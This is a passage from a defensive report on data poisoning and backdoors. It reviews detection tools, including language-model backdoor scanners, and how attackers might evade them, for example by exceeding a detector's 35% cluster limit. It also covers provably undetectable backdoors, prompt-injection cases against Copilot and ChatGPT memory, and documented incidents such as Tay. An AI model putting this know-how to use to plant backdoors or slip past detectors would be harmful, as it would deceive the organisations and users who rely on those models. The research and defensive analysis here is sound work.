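The bank transfer attack combines two effects. Many of the detectors' inputs summarize a customer's history, such as the number of transfers to the same account in the past 30 days. Once the bank accepts a few small frauds, the victim's history includes transfers to the thief's account, so a larger transfer to it looks less unusual. This would happen even if the bank never retrained its detector. Retraining can also make the detector less likely to flag other customers' transfers.

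### Safeguards missing from the experiments

The clearest omission in the bank transfer experiment is how victims would react. In the simulation, only the detector can catch a fraud, because customers never check their balances and call the bank. The greedy attacker stole up to €11,700 per victim on average over two months, even without knowing anything about the detector. Real customers would probably notice losses of this size and report them, which would give the bank the correct labels.

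*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) lists the delay before a bank learns whether a transaction was fraudulent among the challenges that distinguish fraud detection from image recognition, and calls for tests of attacks under such delays. If the simulated bank had waited 60 days for complaints before using a transfer for training, almost none of the false records would have reached the detector during the two-month attack, but the detector would also have been trained on new scams two months late.

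Banks can also use fixed rules alongside a model, such as blocking transfers of more than €1,000 to any account the customer first paid less than a month ago. That rule would limit the theft however badly the attacker had corrupted the detector. None of the six simulated detectors had such a rule, but they did have an unusually low threshold for suspicion, flagging 4–9% of legitimate transfers in tests before the attack. A bank that could not handle so many false alarms would have to raise the threshold, which would probably let more frauds through.

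A basic review of the training data might have exposed the insurance attack. If 2% of the million claims were fraudulent, flipping 5% of all labels would relabel 49,000 genuine claims as frauds and 1,000 frauds as genuine, raising the number of recorded frauds from 20,000 to 68,000. If a bank had 1,000 frauds among a million transactions, relabelling 100 of them as genuine would reduce the count only to 900, which the bank could mistake for a month with less fraud.

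## Tests of methods to detect, remove and withstand poisoning

Counting labels can expose a crude attack, but a backdoor may need only a few dozen poisoned records, each of which looks plausible. Researchers have therefore developed tools that look for traces of poisoning in trained models. Developers who have the training data can use these traces to find suspect examples, while customers who receive only the finished model have to test the model itself.

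### Finding suspect training examples

Two methods from 2018 are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use them as baselines. Both examine the features a network calculates in its later layers. A genuinely clear X-ray and a poisoned one may both have the label "clear", but the network relies on the trigger only in the poisoned one, so their features often differ.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed these steps:

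1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the features $R(x_i)$ of every example with that label and calculate their average, $\bar{R}$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the features vary most.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \bigl((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\bigr)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose 100 X-rays have the label "clear". Along $v$, the 95 genuine ones lie at 0 and the five poisoned ones at 10. The average is 0.5, so each genuine X-ray scores 0.25 and each poisoned one 90.25.

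The method removes 1.5 times as many examples from each class as the developer thinks an attacker could have poisoned in total, because the developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose. If the developer allows for 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the method removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed images are clean.

In their main experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class of CIFAR-10. With 500, at most seven remained after the removal step, and the retrained networks gave the attacker's label to images containing the trigger about as often as networks trained without poisoned images. In one test with 250 poisoned images, 57 remained, but the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

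The theory behind the method guarantees a separation if the average features of the genuine and poisoned examples are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the two averages, $\sigma$ bounds the standard deviation within each group, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the label's examples. The required distance is about 11 standard deviations if 5% of the examples are poisoned and about 24 if 1% are. An attacker can also make the features of poisoned and clean examples more similar. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method flagged 135 images per set, but in most tests none of the flagged images was poisoned.

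In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also sorted the training examples by label. They reduced each example's features to ten numbers and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to split each label's examples into two clusters.

Because k-means always produces two clusters, the developer has to check whether the split reflects poisoning. Clean examples usually split fairly evenly, at most 70 to 30, whereas poisoned examples tended to form a small, separate cluster. A slower but more reliable check is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. The new network would label most genuine clear X-rays "clear" but the poisoned ones "pneumonia".

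The clusters almost perfectly separated poisoned digits, traffic signs and film reviews from genuine ones. However, 10–33% of the examples in the attacked classes were poisoned, and the triggers were conspicuous. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that activation clustering could not distinguish clean from triggered images when the backdoor had arisen without an attacker, as with the "natural" trojans described earlier.

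### A combined detector for X-rays

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, gave each example a score based half on its spectral rank within its label and half on whether clustering had flagged it. Tamang tested this on 4,708 small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, with a white square as the trigger and five training runs per condition. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

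| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Poison flagged by clustering | Spectral AUROC | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

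In the last row, the backdoor worked almost every time and the detector was nearly useless. To limit false alarms, the detector ignores any cluster with more than 35% of a label's examples. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attacker had added 5,000 poisoned images to a class with 5,000 genuine ones, so half of the class was poisoned. Tamang thinks this may be why clustering failed but has no explanation for why the spectral method failed.

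The scoring formula may fail to distinguish two groups of equal size. For example, if 50 X-rays lie at 0 and 50 at 10, the average is 5 and every X-ray scores 25.

An attacker who knew about the 35% limit might therefore evade the detector by adding more poison, though Tamang did not test attackers who adapt to the detector. A poisoning rate of about 5.4% would exceed the limit for a class that makes up 10% of the data, and 0.54% would be enough for a rare disease with 1% of the images. A developer who counted labels might notice that the class had grown by half.

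Clustering raised no false alarms on clean X-rays. It also raised none in three of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, but in the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, for unknown reasons. Requiring both methods to agree might reduce such errors, but in one X-ray run it cut the share of poisoned images found from 100% to 61.7%.

### Starting from a few known poisons

The cleaning method in *SAGE* requires an expert to verify a few examples first. In the CIFAR-10 tests, these were two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. A network trained on a different dataset measures how similar every other image is to these 22. The estimated probability that image $i$ is poisoned is

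$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to verified image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches count. For example, let $\tau$ be 10, and suppose that an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images. Its estimated probability is 0.67, and the method removes it because this is above 0.5.

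The method found an average of 480 to 500 of the 500 poisoned images in tests against the feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching attacks. After it removed the images it flagged, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean, but these numbered only about 270 to 510, at most 1% of the dataset. Another defence, EPIC, matched one of these attack success rates but removed about 20,000 images.

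The results were weaker for clean-label backdoors. The table shows attack success rates after cleaning for four attacks that poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10:

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SAGE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 27.2% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 46.2% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 34.0% | 7.2% |

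The three "Wicked" attacks poison selected images, and activation clustering had almost no effect on them. FLARE, a newer method that examines all the hidden layers, suppressed every attack but reduced clean accuracy from about 95% to between 46% and 55%, too low for the model to be usable.

The two verified poisons may be hard to obtain. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with correct labels and altered features. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and an inspector recognises 14% of the poison, finding two examples would take about 1,400 inspections on average. The *SAGE* researchers did not test adaptive attackers. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisons less alike, though this might weaken the attack.

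### Reconstructing a trigger from a finished model

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way for a customer without the training data to search for a trigger. The method relies on the fact that a backdoor creates a shortcut to one label. Turning any digit into a convincing 4 normally requires changing many pixels, but if a small square activates a backdoor for 4, changing the pixels in that square is enough.

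For each label $y_t$, the method looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to nearly all clean images:

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \sum_x \mathcal{L}\bigl(F_\Theta((1-m)x + m\Delta),\, y_t\bigr) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ determines how strongly the patch covers each pixel, and $\Delta$ contains the patch's colours. The first term rewards patches that produce the label, the second penalises large patches, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

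The method then checks whether one label needs an unusually small patch. Suppose the patches for five labels have sizes 12, 90, 100, 105 and 110. Their median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. The smallest patch is 88 below the median, so its anomaly index is 88 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 5.9. The method flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and clean versions of them. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. However, in a backdoored face recognition model with 1,283 people, the method also flagged 23 labels that the attacker had not targeted. Checking every label in that model took 5.2 hours, though a shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours. In one model, the reconstructed patch was in a different place from the real trigger and less than a tenth of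 its size, but it still activated the backdoor.

This outlier test cannot work on a model with only two labels, such as "repaid" and "defaulted". Both patch sizes are then equally far from their median, so the anomaly index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67. A bank would need to compare the patch sizes with something else, such as those from models it knows are clean.

### The TrojAI competitions

Researchers who test a detector on their own backdoors may unintentionally choose ones it can easily detect. TrojAI, a US intelligence programme described by Reese and colleagues, reduced this problem by having evaluators at NIST and elsewhere, rather than the competing teams, build the test models. Its competitions began in 2020 with image classifiers. Later rounds added models for text, object detection, malware and network traffic, and, in 2024, large language models.

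The programme's final report (January 2026) compares two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had reference models for comparison, but the anomalies were too faint to detect in large models. Trigger reconstruction was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions, especially on larger models, but it requires much more computation.

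Detectors often failed when the teams moved them from one type of model to another, and adapting them took significant work. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a detector tested on photographs will work on patient records. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

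### Scanning language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) reported some progress towards a practical backdoor scanner for language models whose parameters anyone can download. Language models tend to memorise training text, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of poisoned examples. It then tests possible triggers from these fragments for unusual effects on the model's output and internal processing.

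*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest commercial models.

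Thirteen clean models are too few to measure the false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. Even a low false alarm rate matters if backdoors are rare. If ten of 10,000 downloadable models had backdoors, a scanner with an 88% detection rate and a 2% false alarm rate would flag about nine of them, along with about 200 clean models.

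The scanner also fails if the model has not memorised the poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. They instead train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy never learns the backdoor. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts that activate the backdoor or nearly do.

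The method was tested on eight backdoored models, among others. For prompts with the trigger, the difference between the models was 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger will more likely test prompts that only resemble it. For those, the difference was 0.5 to 33 standard deviations above that average, so some backdoors would be hard to notice. The method produces a ranked list of suspicious prompts, which a person must interpret.

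Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. They report that this attacker could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. This is better evidence than a test against attackers who don't know about the method, but there may be other ways to evade it.

Some backdoors respond to more than one trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the attacker's original trigger could also produce harmful answers. This may make a backdoor easier to find, but it means blocking one reconstructed trigger might not be enough.

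### Removing a backdoor

A developer who has identified the poisoned examples can delete them and retrain the model. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested a faster method on images of handwritten digits. They corrected the labels of the poisoned images and continued training the model on those images alone. This took 14 passes through the corrected images, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to train a new model. Error rates on a mixture of clean and poisoned images fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

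A customer who has only the finished model cannot do this, and ordinary safety training may leave the backdoor in place, as in the experiments described earlier. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but disabling them did not necessarily stop the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed it. Unlike a customer, the researchers knew the triggers.

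*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its inputs, and that improved the removal of backdoors when the trigger was unknown. Reese and colleagues still conclude that nobody can yet reliably remove a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance, and that some of the vulnerability may remain after a repair appears to have worked.

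### Voting among separately trained models

Another approach is to accept that some poison will get through and limit its effect. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided the training data into separate parts, trained one model on each and combined the models' predictions by vote.

Suppose that a bank trains 50 loan models in this way and they vote 38 to 12 to refuse an applicant. A poisoned record enters only one part, so it can affect only one model and change only one vote. Twelve inserted records could therefore reduce the result to 26 to 24 at worst, and the bank would still refuse the applicant. A thirteenth could produce a tie. In general, if the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the number of insertions that cannot change the result is at least

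$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

If the vote is 38 to 12, the result is guaranteed to stay the same when up to 12 votes change. The bank has to assign each record to a part using only that record's content, so that adding one record does not move others. An altered record may therefore move from one part to another and could change two votes, so the guarantee covers only six altered records.

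Unlike the detection results above, this guarantee holds against attackers who know exactly how the defence works, whatever trigger or label they use. It applies separately to each prediction, and predictions decided by a close vote get little protection. It establishes only that those few records could not have changed the prediction, which may still be wrong.

Levine and Feizi's method can withstand only a small number of poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, it could guarantee at least half of its predictions against nine insertions. If the training data were split into 50 parts, an attacker with 250 poisoned records could put five in each, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

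Each model also has much less data to learn from. A hospital with 10,000 X-rays could give each of 50 models only 200, and if it had 40 images of a rare tumour, at least ten models would get none. A bank could easily train 50 small loan models, but training 50 large language models would be very expensive.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The voting guarantee assumes that whoever trains the models is honest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest contractor who controls the training can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. An efficient test is one that needs only a practical amount of computation, unlike trying every possible input.

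"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two kinds of backdoor that a contractor hired to train a model could hide in it. The first can be added to any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The altered model checks whether part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest. If so, it gives the output the contractor chose, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A customer who can only submit inputs and see outputs has no practical way to find even one input on which the two models differ. However, a customer who can read the model's parameters might notice the part that checks signatures.

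The other kind remains undetectable even if the customer has all the parameters and the training data. The proof covers only certain simple models that begin with a layer of randomly chosen features. The contractor trains on the genuine data but secretly chooses the "random" features so that a small, specific change to any input alters the result. Searching the training data would find nothing, because this method does not poison it.

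The proofs rule out a universal test that could certify any model from an untrusted contractor as clean. A bank that trains its own model, with its own data and random numbers, avoids this particular attack. The proofs don't establish that an outsider who adds a few records can create an undetectable backdoor, or that every backdoor in a modern neural network is undetectable.

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that developers may be able to neutralise backdoors without first detecting them perfectly.

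### What an ordinary organisation could notice

A bank or hospital that trains its own models can search the training data, compare labels with original records and investigate suspicious clusters in the data. If it downloads a trained model, it can at least scan the parameters. If it uses a model through a supplier's online service, it normally sees only the outputs and cannot run most of the tests described here.

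Without special tests, staff might notice a sudden fall in accuracy, a run of complaints or several strange errors with something in common, or a supplier might warn its customers. But faulty equipment, changing customer behaviour and ordinary data errors can cause similar problems, and a backdoor that nobody has activated causes no visible errors.

A survey can count only the attacks that respondents detect or suspect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 organisations have a poisoned model and only two of those 20 notice. If 5% of the other 980 wrongly blame poisoning for an ordinary fault, that adds 49 reports. Reported prevalence would be 5.1%, compared with a true figure of 2%, and the survey would miss 18 of the 20 real victims.

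## Recorded incidents

Public records describe very few cases in which someone deliberately altered training data outside a laboratory. The best known involve a chatbot, a spam filter and anti-virus software, not a bank or hospital. To confirm a case, an investigator needs evidence that someone altered the data on purpose, that a model was then trained on it, and that the model's behaviour changed as a result. Most published accounts lack evidence for at least one of these points.

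### A confirmed case: Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on 23 March 2016. Users of the message board 4chan coordinated to send it racist and abusive messages, and it began posting similar ones. Microsoft suspended Tay's Twitter account within 16 hours of the launch, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The company apologised two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

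Some of Tay's offensive tweets had nothing to do with training. Tay would tweet whatever a user told it to after the words "repeat after me" (CNN, 2016), which it could have done without learning anything. Other tweets suggest that it did learn. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism", according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI.

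A single strange answer is weak evidence of poisoning, because chatbots also make odd associations without an attacker's help. But according to MITRE's catalogue of AI attacks, *ATLAS* (2020), Tay used its conversations as training data, and abusive messages skewed that data until Tay repeated the abuse to innocent users. Tay is therefore the clearest confirmed case, although the tweets alone don't show how many it had learned and how many it was repeating on command. The harm was offensive messages and the loss of a product. The attackers needed no special access, because Microsoft had let anyone on the internet contribute to the training data.

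### Attempts with unknown effects

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can report a message as "not spam". Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift the boundary between what the filter blocks and what it lets through. Google recorded at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them worked.

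He recommends three safeguards that could make such an attack fail. The first is to limit how much any small group of users contributes to the training data. If 100 accounts each report 1,000 spam emails as legitimate, they add 100,000 false labels, but a limit of ten reports per account reduces this to 1,000. Developers can also run the new filter alongside the old one on the same emails and compare the results. Finally, they can refuse to release a filter that misclassifies any message in a carefully checked test set.

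Fraud models that learn from customers' complaints could face a similar attack. However, banks check each new customer's identity, so opening hundreds of bank accounts would be harder than opening hundreds of email accounts.

The evidence is weaker for an attack on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for anti-virus companies to examine. ATLAS dates the case to 2020 and credits the security company McAfee with discovering it. McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Many samples had arrived within a short time, all with the same creation time and 74–98% of their code in common. Someone had used a program called metame to turn one file into many variants.

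Most of the variants would not run, but several anti-virus companies began to classify them as that ransomware. According to ATLAS, this poisoned the dataset that machine learning models use to recognise the family. The entry lists no references, identifies no attacker and doesn't name a model that trained on the files or became less accurate. The uploader may have wanted to corrupt anti-virus models, or may have been testing metame. The case shows that junk files can be mislabelled in a shared source of training data, but it doesn't show that they damaged a model.

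Data poisoning is also hard to prove when websites mass-produce text for language models to absorb. A chatbot may repeat a false claim from such a site because it was trained on the text or because it found the text in a web search while answering. Only the first counts as data poisoning under the definition used here. A tester can rule out web search by switching it off, but the model could still have learned the claim from another source.

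The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents. One entry, *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), describes a covert industry that puts false data and backdoors into large AI models, and attributes misinformation and disrupted markets to these attacks. But the entry's summary is AI-generated and does not identify an attacker, affected model or victim, so it can't confirm a specific case. The OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views.

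Some opponents of AI now openly try to corrupt scraped data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes an online movement whose members want to make future models less useful by having them train on large amounts of misleading material. The Iocaine program described earlier can supply such material by trapping crawlers in a maze of generated pages.

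The intention is clear in this case, but the effect is uncertain. General damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, which is likely to be small. If 10,000 supporters each got 100 pages of 1,000 tokens past a developer's filters, they would contribute a billion tokens, or 0.01% of a dataset of 10 trillion. The same people could plant a backdoor with far fewer pages if they all used one trigger, but ordinary users would never type the trigger, so the chatbot would not get worse for them.

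### Demonstrations by researchers

Researchers have attacked copies of real systems, and writers sometimes list these tests alongside incidents. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. The attacker could also make it block particular emails that a victim wanted to receive. The researchers experimented on a filter they ran themselves, almost ten years before the attempts on Gmail that Google recorded.

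In July 2023, researchers at Mithril Security altered a public language model to give a false answer to a factual question, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. They called it PoisonGPT. ATLAS lists it as an exercise, its term for attacks that researchers carry out to demonstrate a weakness. ATLAS gives the same label to Carlini and colleagues' study of expired domains, which showed that an attacker could buy part of a dataset but did not poison anyone's data.

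In another exercise, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed private registries, which are online stores of packaged software. Outsiders could change the contents of about 70% of them. The researchers also found more than 1,000 different AI models in the registries. An attacker could have replaced a model with an altered one, but the ATLAS entry includes no report that anyone did.

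In the exercise most relevant to finance, researchers from Microsoft found 54 Android apps whose models were vulnerable to a backdoor attack, including some used for financial services, face authentication and recognising banknotes. The attack adds the backdoor to a finished model inside the app without changing the training data.

### Sabotage and other attacks that were not data poisoning

In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. TechNode (2024) reported that the company accused him of tampering with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team shared its resources. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. He repeatedly denied involvement.

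These allegations do not concern altered training examples. Insurance Journal (2024) described the target as "training infrastructure", and legal experts quoted by TechNode thought the sum matched direct losses such as wasted computing power. An attacker can cause real damage by wasting a training run without corrupting what the model learns. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its large models or commercial projects.

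The size of the loss is disputed too. Social media posts claimed that the sabotage involved 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance called "seriously exaggerated". The headline of Rogelberg's article *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (2024) nevertheless put the damage at $10 million, about nine times what ByteDance asked for in court.

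Other attacks have "poison" in their names because they put something harmful where an AI system will find it. In a 2025 incident that ATLAS calls "Poisoned Postmark MCP Server", someone published a tool that let AI agents send emails. Once it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the publisher released a new version that secretly copied every email to the attacker. This was malicious software, and no model was trained on it. In another case, a researcher hid instructions in a shared document that made ChatGPT store false facts in its memory of a user. The false facts would affect that user's later conversations but leave the model's parameters unchanged.

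In 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. They sent an email containing false bank details to an organisation. When an employee asked Copilot where to send a payment, it found the email and presented the attacker's account as the right one. The organisation could lose money this way. Copilot had not trained on the email, so this was not data poisoning, though it could easily be mistaken for a case of it in finance.

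### The search for cases in finance and healthcare

A search of the July 2026 version of ATLAS found no confirmed case of data poisoning at a bank, insurer or hospital. The search covered the 67 cases numbered 1 to 67, of which ATLAS classes 49 as exercises and 18 as incidents. By their descriptions, the incidents fall into these groups:

| What happened | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Someone put misleading examples into training data | 2 | Tay, VirusTotal |
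| Attackers tried to fool a finished model | 5 | False identities, altered logos on fake websites |
| Attackers spread malicious code through AI software or model files | 4 | Infected models on Hugging Face |
| Attackers hijacked, misused or copied AI services | 6 | Stolen passwords for cloud services |
| Researchers found exposed code and data | 1 | Clearview AI, a face recognition company |

The incidents closest to finance all involve false identities. Two people in China collected $77 million through false invoices after using videos made from photographs to fool a tax office's face recognition system. A man in the United States wore wigs that matched the photos on his forged driving licences, and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. Criminals can also buy a tool called ProKYC, which creates false documents and videos to pass the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges.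 All three attacks were evasion, because the attackers changed the input to a model that was already trained. None of the 67 cases involves a hospital.

This result applies only to ATLAS. The search did not cover every entry in the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, or notices from health and financial regulators, so those sources could contain a case. The OECD's entry on China does not name a bank or hospital.

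Material on data poisoning written for finance and healthcare mostly describes what could happen. The insurance broker Gallagher describes hypothetical attackers mislabeling a hospital's medical images or corrupting a bank's fraud detection data, and Abtahi and colleagues constructed eight scenarios for healthcare. *Anthropic*, an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that asset managers and hedge funds now see data poisoning as a top risk. It quotes compliance managers who warned that a few hundred bad documents "could move billions in assets". Their concern may be justified, but they were predicting what an attack could do, not reporting one.

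### Why records miss attacks

An attack enters a public record only if somebody detects it and then makes it public. Let $d$ be the chance that an organisation detects a poisoned model and $p$ the chance that it tells the public once it has. If there have been $n$ attacks, and each has the same independent chance of becoming public, the probability that the record is empty is

$$(1 - dp)^n$$

Suppose that hospitals detect 10% of attacks and publicise 20% of those they detect, so that each attack has a 2% chance of becoming public. The public record would then be empty about half the time after 34 attacks, and about 5% of the time after 148. The detection and disclosure rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The example shows only that an empty record is consistent with either no attacks or dozens of them.

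Poisoning can be hard to detect. Google could see the attempts on Gmail because they involved enormous numbers of reports, but an employee who changes 85 patient records would leave much less evidence.

An organisation that finds poisoned data may have no duty to report it. Rules on data breaches mainly concern leaks of personal information, and a false label in a training archive does not leak any. A bank also has reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement could worry customers and reveal the weakness to other criminals. A company that knows what happened may also delay disclosure, as ByteDance did when it dismissed the intern in August 2024 but confirmed this publicly only in October, after rumours had spread on social media.

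MITRE describes ATLAS as documenting reported cases and says it is working on more secure ways to share incidents. The number of cases more than doubled between April 2025 and July 2026, but this partly reflects how many people submitted them. Nine of the new cases are incidents, and none of those involves poisoned training data. The two ATLAS incidents that involve poisoning are from 2016 and 2020. Either confirmed poisoning has remained rare while other attacks on AI have multiplied, or organisations are much worse at noticing poisoning than other attacks.

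### How records overcount

One event can appear in several databases. Tay has an entry in ATLAS, one in AVID (a database of AI vulnerabilities) and one in the AI Incident Database. The VirusTotal case has two entries, because AVID (2023) copied it from ATLAS. Adding up these entries would give five cases of poisoning instead of two.

Later descriptions can also make a demonstration sound like a real attack. Trend Micro describes its own study of exposed registries as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack", but ATLAS lists the study as an exercise and describes tampering with models, not training data. A reader who saw only Trend Micro's description could reasonably count the study as a real attack.

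ATLAS accurately marks training data poisoning as "realized", the highest of its three grades, which means that attackers have used the technique outside research. The grade doesn't indicate how often they have done so, but a security manager at a bank could easily read it as a sign that such attacks are common.

Warnings about healthcare and finance can also rely on older cases from other sectors. *Building Trustworthy AI* (2024), a summary of the threat by the security company Nisos, cites the attacks on Gmail and Tay as real-world examples, then warns of far-reaching effects on critical systems in healthcare and finance. The warning may prove right, but the examples are a spam filter that may have withstood the attack and a chatbot that Microsoft switched off within a day.

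## Surveys and breach studies of how often organisations are hit

Surveys can reach organisations that would never announce an attack, so they may find cases that incident databases miss. Two studies give very different figures for data poisoning. In a poll of security managers, 26% reported that their organisation had experienced AI data poisoning in the past year. A study of organisations that had suffered a data breach implies a figure of about 2%.

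### A poll of 3,001 security managers

The 26% comes from IO (2025), a company formerly known as ISMS.online. IO paid the polling firm Censuswide to survey 3,001 people who manage information security, 2,000 of them in the UK and 1,001 in the US, between 23 July and 7 August 2025. The survey asked which types of security incident their business had experienced in the last 12 months, and they could choose several. The table shows some of the results that Muncaster gives in *The state of information security report 2025* (2025), which IO published:

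| Type of incident | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach | 31% | 21% |
| Phishing | 30% | 12% |
| Cloud breach | 27% | 10% |
| AI data poisoning | 26% | No figure |
| Network intrusion | 24% | 16% |
| Authentication breach | 20% | 2% |
| Deepfakes | 20% | 33% |
| Ransomware | 19% | 29% |
| Supply chain compromise | 15% | 7% |

Poisoning was apparently more common than ransomware. This is surprising because a victim can hardly overlook ransomware, while a poisoned model may show no visible sign. The survey has no 2024 figure, so it can't show whether poisoning has become more common.

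The sample is large enough to make random error small. The usual margin for a share of 26% among 3,001 people is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{3{,}001}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points either way. But this formula assumes that the respondents are a random sample of security managers and that they answer correctly. A larger sample would not help if many of them misunderstood the question.

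IO's press release describes data poisoning as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems, which matches the definition used here. But neither the release nor the full report mentions giving respondents a definition, so a manager might have counted one of the similar problems described earlier, such as a false document in a chatbot's search index. A manager could also have counted a failed attempt as something the business had "experienced".

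Muncaster links the attacks to companies that build their own systems on large language models. Many businesses only use AI that a supplier has trained. If half of the surveyed businesses trained or fine-tuned their own model, and only those could report poisoning, 52% of them would have had to report it to produce an overall figure of 26%. The others could have received a poisoned model from a supplier, but they would have struggled to recognise it.

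Even so, 86% of respondents felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the detection tests described earlier, in which specialists with full access to a model missed some backdoors. It may reflect general optimism, since 97% were also confident that they could respond to a major incident.

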